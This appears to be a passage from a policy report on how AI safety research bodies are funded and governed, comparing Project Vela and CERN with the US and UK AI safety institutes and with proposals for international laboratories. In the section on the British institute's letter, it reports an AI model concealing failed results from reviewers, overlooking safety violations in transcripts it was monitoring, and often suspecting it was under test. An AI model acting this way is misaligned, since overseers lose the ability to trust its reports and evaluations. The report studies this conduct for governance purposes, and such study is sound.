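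The most useful product was probably the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which had about 120 stations in some 60 countries by the late 1960s. Earlier stations had used different instruments and unreliable clocks, so researchers struggled to compare their records. The new stations all had the same equipment. Local institutions ran them and sent their records to the United States for copying, and anyone could buy the copies cheaply. The Soviet Union and China did not take part, but seismic waves from their territory reached stations elsewhere.

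With these records, seismologists learned to tell most explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault. For the same initial jolt, an earthquake usually sends stronger waves along the Earth's surface. Comparing these waves worked less well for small events, whose surface waves are hard to measure. The network also supplied some of the best evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, although ARPA had not funded it for that purpose.

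### The same results on both sides of the test ban

Early results from Vela helped supporters of a test ban. In 1962 they indicated that distant stations could detect explosions better than officials had thought, and that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions than they had thought. The Kennedy administration then reduced the number of inspections it wanted on Soviet soil from as many as twenty a year to seven. The Soviets offered two or three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground.

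Opponents relied on a different line of research. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, had calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, reducing its signal by a factor of as much as 300. In 1966 ARPA tested the idea in Mississippi with a small nuclear device, in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a salt dome. The cavity made the signal about 70 times weaker. Opponents could point out that muffling worked, and supporters could answer that it worked less well than Latter had predicted and that a country trying to cheat would have to dig an enormous hole in secret. The experiment had a protective purpose, but a potential cheat could also learn from it how well muffling worked.

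Another dispute began after 1974, when the two governments agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of a depends on the rock. The rock beneath the Nevada test site is hotter than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan and absorbs more of the signal, so the same explosion produces a stronger seismic signal in Kazakhstan. Suppose b is 0.75 and a is 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada value would overestimate the size of a Soviet explosion by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three, and would mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one of about 440 kilotons.

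In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. University seismologists, some of whom DARPA had funded, replied that officials had not corrected enough for the difference in rock. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the results supported the seismologists.

ARPA, a military agency, had paid for much of the research that undermined the administration's charge. It helped that the armed forces wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing whether or not there was a treaty, so ARPA could think the research worthwhile without favoring a ban. It also helped that ARPA left most of the seismology unclassified. If the only data had come from the Air Force's secret detection network, outsiders would have had little basis for contradicting officials. The seismologists had the records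 and could publish what they found, although they did not control the program's money or overall agenda.

Vela's satellites had fewer independent users. On September 22, 1979, one of them recorded a double flash over the southern ocean, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. An explosion would have been awkward for President Carter because suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel. A White House panel led by Jack Ruina, a former director of ARPA, concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion and that a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite. Analysts at several government laboratories and intelligence agencies disagreed. The panel may have been sincere, but outsiders could not check the flash against another network's records, as they could with an underground test, and the dispute is still unresolved.

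Vela suggests that a defense ministry could be a workable sponsor for some AI safety research, especially methods for detecting what a rival is doing. But seismologists could record a Soviet explosion from abroad without Soviet permission, while a similar AI program would need developers to grant it access because researchers can't measure an unreleased model remotely.

### CERN's treaty and its budget

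CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has defined its purpose more strictly than any of the other programs. Under Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The members amended the convention in 1971 to allow a second laboratory but kept this wording, which also appears in the earlier text on file with the FCDO (1960), Britain's foreign ministry.

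The convention limits CERN's own work, while other laboratories have tried to limit how their results are used. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) compares CERN with the institute at Dubna in Russia, which declares that its results may be used "only for peaceful purposes". Dubna's rule is harder to enforce than CERN's, though it sounds stronger. CERN's members can see whether the laboratory has taken on a military project, but nobody can check what every weapons laboratory does with published results.

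The rules on money and votes support the clause. Each member has one vote in CERN's governing council, however much it pays. Contributions follow national income, averaged over three years, and the council can cap any member's share. Germany, the largest contributor, paid about a fifth of the total in 2022. The council needs a two-thirds majority to adopt the budget or to appoint or dismiss a director-general. Existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one, and every member must accept any change to the convention. A large country could threaten to leave, but it could not outvote the others or buy a military program.

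CERN's staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and its members promise not to try to influence them. The director-general may accept gifts only if their conditions don't conflict with CERN's purposes. Hoos and Irgens, who want Europe to build a CERN for AI, attribute CERN's success partly to its purely public funding and to the treaty that gives it stable funding for decades. CERN's protections depend much less on one person's standing or one year's budget than OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team did.

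The main objection is that CERN's research had little military or commercial value. High-energy particle physics has given its sponsors prestige and trained scientists, but no weapon and few products that a company could have kept for itself. Europe's governments did their practical nuclear work elsewhere. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, and France was already moving toward one when CERN opened. CERN's treaty excluded military work, but the field was already unlikely to attract any. Its planners had chosen particle accelerators over a nuclear reactor partly because reactors raised military and industrial questions that would have made cooperation harder.

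This was less obvious in the early 1950s than it is now. Hoos and Irgens write that the founding countries wanted to understand atomic technology for the sake of their economies and sovereignty. Nuclear physics had produced the atomic bomb only a few years earlier, and nobody could rule out that larger accelerators would reveal something of military value. The treaty's limits therefore mattered at first, though the physics soon made them easy to keep.

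CERN did once produce something with enormous commercial value. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989, and CERN put the software in the public domain in 1993. This fits the convention's rule on openness, but few people at CERN then knew how much the Web would be worth, so it is hard to say what CERN's members would have done if they had expected the Web to create some of the world's richest companies.

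CERN has also had to judge whether its own work was dangerous. Some people feared that its Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, might create black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. CERN commissioned two reviews by physicists, who found no danger. They argued mainly that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. People close to the project were judging its safety, as with the Manhattan Project's calculations about setting fire to the atmosphere. But CERN's argument was public, and physicists with no stake in the collider could check it.

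Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that research into a technology's risks offers private investors little return and so depends on public money. If he is right, AI safety might resemble particle physics, and a laboratory that did only risk research would have little that its sponsors wanted to take for themselves. However, he doubts that a CERN for AI would work in practice, partly because the conditions that produced CERN were unusual. RLHF is another reason for doubt, since it was safety research that turned out to have great commercial value.

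## Government AI safety institutes under political and commercial pressure

An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, around an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, and several other governments soon followed. These institutes lack the protection of CERN, whose members wrote its purpose into a treaty that no single government can change. Neither Britain nor the United States passed a law to create its institute, so later officials could just as easily rename it, redirect it or leave it without a leader, and all three have happened to the American institute.

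### The American institute's three names

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The institute could not require anyone to submit a model. According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to share new models with the institute before and after release, and the institute and its British counterpart tested one of them together before deployment.

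In June 2025 the Trump administration re-established the U.S. AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while keeping that AI secure. He also assigned it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. These duties come close to a dual mandate like the Atomic Energy Commission's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, described the change as a shift in emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation.

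After it was renamed, the center kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and on May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would also submit new models before release. The center also began studying Chinese AI. The president's AI Action Plan required it to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and it published reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Finding those weaknesses is safety research because they could harm users, but the reports also helped American companies. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who supports the center, praised it for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

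The center was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order in September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the administration's term for AI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI". Because the new term applies across the government, the second renaming is much weaker evidence of a change in the center's mission than the first.

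### Four days, then three months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the center's director. The administration removed him four days later. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote that many people attributed his removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Earlier in the year the administration had declared the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

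There is a reasonable case against letting Burns lead the testing of models from Anthropic, his former employer, but officials could have considered it before they hired him, and they could have kept him out of decisions about the company. The American and British institutes recruit from the companies they test because few other people have the skills. A government will struggle to find a competent director if it excludes everyone from those companies, and it is applying a political test if it excludes only people from a company it dislikes.

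Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Stanciuc reported that Fall resigned, while Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out too. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of the center. In early November the center still had no permanent leader.

### The halt in published reports

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report. The instruction came amid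 concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

That is a legitimate reason to withhold some details, as the government's advisers asked journals to do for the bird flu papers in 2011. But the center's instruction covered its public reports in general, so it also blocked findings that would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

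The June order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, which is part of the center's field. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials told the Journal that this duplicated work the center was already doing. Budd wrote to the White House on June 26 to ask that the center keep its role and publish its research where possible. He welcomed the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies test models better.

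The center did publish at least one more assessment. In July, it and the British institute reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In August, though, Khanna complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The halt also covered results that would have embarrassed Chinese AI companies, so a wish to protect their American rivals can't fully explain it.

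The Commerce Department also deleted its web page on the agreements giving the center access to models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, as The Next Web reported in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The companies may still be submitting their models, but without the page it is harder for outsiders to know what they promised and whether they are doing it.

### Closer to the White House

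In November the Associated Press reported that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current employees. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worry that officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this hard to detect, since there may be no written order for Congress or a court to examine.

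Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and OpenAI had publicly asked policymakers to strengthen it. A small office inside a standards laboratory is easy to ignore, but with the president's attention it could get other agencies to act on its warnings.

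The weakness of this argument is that a patron's support can end suddenly, as it did for OpenAI's Superalignment team when Ilya Sutskever fell out with the chief executive. The center would have a similar problem if it found something that embarrassed the president or a company he favored. By early November it had moved closer to the White House, but its allocation was still $10 million and it had not yet received the money that was supposed to justify doing so.

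### From the taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The British institute began with a more commercial purpose than it has now. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers wanted it to help Britain build and adopt safe versions of these models. Under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned publicly about the race to build AGI, the taskforce concentrated on risks instead. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. This shift shows that political attention can also push a new body toward safety.

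In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the UK's new government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would study serious risks, such as the use of AI for biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, so the government might become a customer of a company whose models its institute tested.

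The new scope left out some harms that affect many people, such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs. But AISI continued to study whether people can keep control of advanced AI, which is safety research by any definition. When it investigated Mythos 5 after the July 2026 test incident, it examined how the model reasoned about harming people, which goes well beyond ordinary computer security.

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry. In November 2024 Kyle promised a law that would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day. The law would also make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Two years later, the institute still describes itself as a research organization within the department, and developers can still withhold a model from it, as Anthropic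 did with Mythos 5.1.

The government's other dealings with developers complicate this access. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services, possible investment in British infrastructure and the sharing of technical information with AISI. Combining these subjects may give ministers more to bargain with, but a dispute over a safety test could also put an investment at risk, and the ministers who want the investment oversee AISI.

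Until the end of September 2026, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. That second job gave her a dual mandate, because it covered economic growth as well as security. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanks her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centers. There is no sign that the dual mandate affected any test result, and an adviser who understands the tests can warn the prime minister quickly. She has since become the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

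### The directors' letter to the prime minister

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to warn that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgment that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

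Part of their evidence came from the institute's own measurements. AISI estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest cyber tasks that a model can complete by itself. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that by February the doubling time was under five months, and that the strongest models since then had improved even faster. If task length doubles every d months,

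growth in one year = 2^(12/d)

With an eight-month doubling time, the tasks are about 2.8 times as long after a year, and with a five-month doubling time, they are about 5.3 times as long. Testers have to build harder tests at the same pace, or the strongest models will pass all of them and the institute will no longer be able to measure their further progress.

Other evidence came from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors cited Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. They also cited OpenAI's estimate that the use of its research agents in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. An outside body could hardly produce such figures alone, so the institute's warning about automated research depended partly on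 what two companies chose to measure and disclose.

The letter is good evidence that officials inside a government department can tell a prime minister something alarming in plain language, but weaker evidence that they can publish it without permission. Burnham asked the institute to release the letter, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), and his office posted it on November 30, the day he discussed it with a parliamentary committee. He used the directors' warning to support his plan for a "Manchester Compact", an agreement on AI safety that he wants from the G20 group of large economies when Britain leads it in 2027. A prime minister who wanted to reassure investors might have kept the letter private.

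The institute has passed a somewhat harder test of its independence by criticizing a named company's product. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, concealed failed results from reviewers during the institute's evaluation. The model also overlooked known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 85 percent of runs it suspected it was being tested. The government had a reason to avoid offending OpenAI, which is about to supply a large share of the resources for another British safety body. In the same months, the American center's reviews of American models were not public.

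Burnham has since asked AISI to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in December, and he has offered its expertise to other countries. This safety work could give the institute's findings more influence abroad, but it also ties the institute to a diplomatic project that the prime minister wants to succeed. If the compact includes weak standards because other governments would accept nothing stronger, the institute's staff will need to be able to say so.

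### Safety budgets and capability budgets

Both governments spend more on making AI useful than on their safety institutes, but the gap is much larger in the United States. The table compares each institute with one major public program for capability development. It includes Canada because the Canadian government announced both kinds of spending together in its 2024 budget. The British institute's annual figure is a rough estimate based on the comparison in the ABC News report.

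| Country | Safety institute | Capability program |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 million a year | Genesis Mission: over $5 billion committed |
| United Kingdom | About $80 million a year, before the £120 million announced in October 2026 | Sovereign AI Fund: up to £500 million at its launch |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | C$2 billion for computing power |

The Genesis Mission's $5 billion in commitments covers several kinds of research and may last for years, so comparing the full sum with the center's $10 million annual allocation would exaggerate the gap. If agencies spread the money over five years, they would spend $1 billion a year, or 100 times the center's allocation. Each of the mission's 278 projects would get an average of about $18 million in total, more than the center receives in a year to evaluate all frontier AI.

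Britain's Sovereign AI Fund invests in British AI companies and helps them get compute. Spread over five years, its initial £500 million would come to £100 million a year, less than twice AISI's annual budget. This comparison somewhat understates the government's support for AI development, because it also pays for supercomputers that help people build AI. But safety researchers use those machines too, and AISI has had priority access to them, so its resources exceed its cash budget.

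Even the new British money includes much that isn't research on the safety of AI models. AISI's £120 million is about a fifth of a security package worth more than £600 million, as Stan reported. The Prime Minister's Office says £500 million from the October Budget will pay for tests of frontier AI. It says the money will also pay for cyber defenses that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and local councils, which is worthwhile but won't show whether the next model can deceive its overseers.

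There is no correct ratio of safety institute funding to capability funding, because testing a model costs far less than building one and a capability program may include its own safety work. An institute needs enough money to test each important model thoroughly and to keep its specialists when companies offer them several times the salary. Congress set the American institute's allocation at up to $10 million in 2024, and it has not changed since, although models have become far more capable and more companies have agreed to submit them for testing.

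### Nvidia's compute and the biosecurity laboratory

Companies have offered to fill part of the gap with in-kind contributions. In October 2026, Nvidia announced a pledge of $250 million over five years, which was not yet under contract. That is $50 million a year, more than half of AISI's regular budget, but the institute won't control most of it. Dina reports that some will go to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

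The pledge is also worth less than its headline figure. Nvidia put its own value on the compute, and nobody has published a price for it. Five days earlier, the company had promised $1 billion over five years to American science, including universities and quantum computing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that capability and safety must advance together. Nvidia has an interest in that view because it sells more chips when people trust AI enough to use it widely, and fewer if governments slow development.

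British researchers could still do a great deal with the compute, and some of them have few other ways to run large experiments, but relying on Nvidia for it could bias which experiments they choose. Work on making AI agents secure fits Nvidia's software and helps its customers, while a study of how governments could use chips to limit the training of dangerous models might hurt its sales. Researchers who hope for another five years of compute may avoid such a study even if Nvidia doesn't forbid it.

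The biosecurity laboratory depends more directly on two AI developers. OpenAI has promised £100 million in compute and model credits, plus access to its models through a biodefense program. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Model credits cover use of a company's service at list price, so they probably cost the company much less than their face value. The laboratory can't use them to pay biologists or buy freezers, so the government's £100 million will have to cover most of those expenses.

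The laboratory's first two tasks are to spot new biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. These tasks mainly use AI as a tool and don't test whether AI is dangerous, so OpenAI and Anthropic can support them with little conflict of interest, and a success would be good publicity. A conflict would arise if the laboratory's scientists discovered that one of the companies' models gave too much help to someone making a pathogen. They would then have to criticize a company whose model their other projects might need.

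The government has taken some precautions. The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit, legally further from ministers than AISI is. Google DeepMind will join some of its research and may provide models, and a British company, Basecamp Research, will share its own models. With several suppliers, the laboratory could replace one that withdrew. But Stan notes that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, or said how many years its £100 million must last. Until the government specifies that period, nobody can tell how long the laboratory could operate if the companies stopped contributing.

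### The international network

The institutes also belong to an international network, which governments agreed to form at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The US Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The original members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have jointly tested the same models, partly to find out how much results depend on the language of a test and on small choices by the testers.

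In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. By then the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. The new title probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved, and it accurately describes what the members do together. But measurement is a narrower task than safety, because a network that promises only to measure can report that a model is good at hacking without saying whether it should be released.

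Common test methods could still be very useful, as common instruments were for seismologists checking the nuclear test ban. If several countries had comparable results, a government would find it harder to dismiss a finding as one laboratory's mistake. But the network has no laboratories of its own and can't make a member publish, so it can't supply the independence its members lack, and it could not prevent the American halt. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests a modest benefit, because a government may find it harder to bury a report it wrote jointly with another. That was an easy case, however, because the assessment concerned a Chinese model that neither government wanted to protect.

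### Capability, national security or neglect

A government can weaken a safety institute in several ways. If the institute shifts toward capability development, its staff start helping to make AI more powerful, more useful or easier to sell. If it shifts toward national security, its staff still study harm, but mainly harm to the state, and outsiders see fewer of the results. If it is neglected, it keeps its official purpose but lacks the money, leaders or authority to pursue it.

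The American center shows signs of all three, though the evidence is thinnest for a drift toward capability. Lutnick's statement gave the center a duty to promote American AI, and the center's reports on Chinese models served both that purpose and a protective one. But nothing in the public record suggests that the center has helped a company build a more capable model, and its agreements with developers were for testing.

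The drift toward national security is much clearer. The June order moved the measurement of cyber abilities into a classified process and let the NSA's director control who sees the results. This could make some tests better, because the NSA knows more about hacking than a standards laboratory does. But nobody outside the government will be able to correct the NSA's estimates. University scientists could correct official estimates of Soviet explosions because the Pentagon's research agency left most of its seismology unclassified.

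The center went months without a permanent director, and its allocation stayed at $10 million. A turn toward national security doesn't explain either fact, since an administration that wanted a powerful security agency for AI would presumably have given it a leader and more money. These are signs that the White House neglected the center or preferred to do the work elsewhere. Commercial pressure is not an obvious cause either, since OpenAI, one of the largest developers, asked for a stronger center. OpenAI may have had its own reasons, because approval from a federal tester could reassure customers and weaken the case for stricter state laws.

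AISI has moved toward national security in its name and in some of its work, but it has kept its research on controlling advanced AI and still publishes findings that companies would dislike. Its budget is growing, so it is not being neglected at present. The pressure toward capability development comes mainly from a department that promotes the industry, a prime minister who wants both growth and safety, and companies that supply its models while negotiating with the government over investment. So far there is little sign that this pressure has changed what the institute reports. Its ability to resist has not been severely tested, because the current prime minister wants to hear its warnings. No law would stop a less interested successor from doing to it what the White House did to the American center.

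## Proposals for an international AI safety research body

One reason to make a safety body international is that if several governments founded it by treaty, no single government could rename it or leave it without a leader, as the White House did with the American center. Another is cost, since few countries can afford the computers that frontier research needs. The proposals differ greatly in how much capability development the body would do.

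*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project that would study models built by others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes a "CERN for AI Safety" with its own large computing cluster. In a proposal published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond calls for a national Manhattan Project that would train dangerous models in order to learn from them. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al. at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, 2025) proposes a European laboratory that would build trustworthy AI and license it to companies.

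Two other plans concern AGI directly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), would give one international institution a monopoly on advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, is about how to make AGI development less dangerous if the US government takes it over.

| Proposal | Purpose | Members | Money | Models | Main safeguards |
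|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Make AI reliable and harder to misuse | At first governments such as the US and UK, AI companies and civil society groups | No figure | Borrowed from developers | Limited membership, information security, internal review |
| CERN for AI Safety (Sastry and colleagues) | Understand and control how AI behaves | Countries, possibly including rivals | Shared public funding, no figure | Left open | Members can hold back money or ask for a pause |
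| Manhattan Project for AI safety (Foundation for American Innovation) | Learn early what very powerful models can do | US government, with companies compelled to join | Several billion dollars | Trains its own and hosts companies' riskiest work | Data centers cut off from outside networks, rules by level of risk |
| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Trustworthy AI and useful applications | EU and nearby countries, UK, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Builds its own | A quarter of resources for basic research, two expert boards |
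| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Build advanced AI as safely as possible | Any country that signs the treaty | Paid by members, no figure | Builds its own and bans others | Strict secrecy, no larger models until current ones are proven safe |
| Centralized AGI project (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*) | Reach AGI before rivals, if that is safe | US government | No figure | Builds its own | Board approval, emergency pauses, protected dissent |

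### Studying models that others build

The AI Safety Project would do the least capability development, but it would depend heavily on companies because it would have to negotiate with them for access to their models. It would recruit leading experts and give them engineers and compute. Three of the plan's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and two had ties to OpenAI, so they knew how closely companies guard their models. They listed access to models as one of the project's two main problems and did not claim to have solved it.

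Ho and colleagues also included a commercial incentive for countries to join the project instead of waiting to read its results for free. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could jointly own its other valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This would also give members a reason to favor research that might lead to a product.

The CERN for AI Safety is one of four versions of a joint AI project that Sastry and colleagues described. The others would lend compute to any large research project, train frontier models, or apply AI to problems such as disease and clean energy. All four could use the same machines, so the members of a safety cluster could switch it to training frontier models without buying anything new. Project Vela's seismographs, by contrast, would have been of little use for weapons work. The members' agreement would have to rule out such a switch.

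Sastry and colleagues discussed another idea in the same paper that might keep a safety budget from shrinking when capability development slows. A government reserve would buy most advanced AI chips and release them at a pace society could handle. It could lend the chips it held back to a joint project, so a project limited to safety research would have more compute during a slowdown. But the reserve would be expensive and would give its managers power over a whole industry.

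### Building models in order to make them safe

Hammond's project would get the leading companies to share their plans in confidence, build secure government data centers, require companies to work together on safety, let outside scientists study large models, and provide computers for training the government's own AI. He sorted research into three levels of risk. Companies could freely extend existing models, would need audits to build somewhat stronger ones, and could do the most dangerous training only in government data centers.

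He compared that last category to the "gain of function" research that made bird flu more transmissible. The comparison also applies to his own project, which would deliberately train some models to behave badly in order to study the hazard. The project's fifth function would give every agency that wanted useful AI a claim on the same computers. He suggested the Energy Department, which now runs the Genesis Mission, as a possible overseer.

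His budget is also out of date. In 2023, several billion dollars was many times the cost of training GPT-4, which he put at no more than $200 million. By January 2025, OpenAI and its partners had announced a $100 billion investment in data centers. A government that wanted to stay years ahead of the companies would now have to spend on a similar scale, and would probably expect more than safety findings in return.

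MAGIC's members would end the race to build stronger models by banning anyone but MAGIC from training a model with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations. Sastry and colleagues put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times that limit, so the ban would have stopped companies from training another model like GPT-4, which was already on sale. MAGIC itself would start at roughly GPT-4's level and look for safer designs with the same abilities. It would move to stronger models only after proving the existing ones safe, and would pause if it could not.

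A laboratory without competitors would have no launch date to meet, which would remove the pressure that did most harm at NASA. But Hausenloy and colleagues left open whether governments would accept such a ban. Their security rules would also make it very hard for staff to object in public, so a researcher who thought MAGIC was moving too fast could tell only the people in charge of it. Scientists would work in separate compartments, could go to prison for revealing classified information, and could not do similar AI work after they left. Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, was able to return to physics in Britain when he quit Los Alamos.

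*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the US government should centralize AGI development. Its most important recommendation is that the project's leaders keep the option of giving up the race if evidence suggests that nobody can build AGI safely. Nobody in the Manhattan Project was responsible for keeping that option open. The seven features Hastings-Woodhouse proposes include a board with legal authority to stop work, and a separate team to develop ways of checking that other countries obey a future treaty.

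### How Europe's CERN for AI became a competitiveness project

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces an early call for a CERN for AI to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist. He wanted a large, interdisciplinary international laboratory that would share its results with the world. Two groups of European researchers made related proposals in open letters. They worried that Europe had not managed to run large collaborations in AI, although it was good at running them in other sciences.

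In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Her stated goal was for Europe to become "a global leader in AI innovation". The same year *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, tried to give the idea a safety purpose by proposing a laboratory whose core mission would be to work out how to make frontier AI reliable. It argued that nobody yet knew how to do this, and that Europe could not leave the problem to foreign companies or solve it by regulation alone. But it also promised economic growth and better security, and based the laboratory's budget on what it would take to compete with the largest American developers.

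In 2025, the same four authors and David Janků published a more detailed plan that made the two purposes harder to separate. Petropoulos and colleagues required the laboratory to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one", even though it might take years to reach the frontier of AI. The laboratory would work on basic research, large models, applications and hardware. To stop quick results from crowding out basic research, they reserved at least 25 percent of spending on compute and staff for it. If the rule covered the whole budget, that would be at least €7.5 billion over three years, more than 200 times the size of Britain's Alignment Project.

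The rule is clearer than OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team because it specifies both compute and staff and would apply for as long as the laboratory exists. Its weakness is the definition of basic research, which includes tools for understanding how models work but also new designs that reason better and make fewer mistakes, which any company would want. The laboratory could meet its quota by working on those designs while doing little research on questions such as whether a model is deceiving its testers.

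The plan for distributing models could create a stronger temptation. The laboratory would first publish its models for anyone to use. Once they became too dangerous for that, it would license them to approved companies in return for funding. If they became too dangerous to license, the laboratory would run them itself and sell access, which Petropoulos and colleagues thought might bring in more money than the laboratory spent on research. Its most dangerous models could then be its most profitable, and the managers would have to decide whether to keep selling access to them.

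Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, went further and suggested paying dividends to the countries and companies that invested, which they recognized would require the laboratory to earn revenue. They insisted that it must not neglect trustworthy AI, and argued that a public laboratory would avoid the competitive pressures on private ones. But a laboratory that owed its members dividends would face some of the same pressures.

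This design is defensible because a laboratory with its own frontier models would not have to ask a company for access, and income from licenses would make it less dependent on any one government. The plan also includes a Mission Alignment Board of experts, which would audit the laboratory and publish some of its findings without interference from managers. Private companies could advise but not govern. But politicians from the member countries would have the final say, and, unlike at CERN, countries that paid more could have more votes.

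Petropoulos and colleagues also departed from the CERN model by preferring a Joint Undertaking to a treaty, so that the laboratory could start sooner. A Joint Undertaking is a public-private research body set up under existing EU law. The EU's supercomputing program used this form and was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. A treaty would take years, but it would also be much harder to change. AI chips last about four years, so the laboratory would soon need billions of euros for new ones, and each replacement would give its sponsors a chance to set new conditions.

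### What the Commission built

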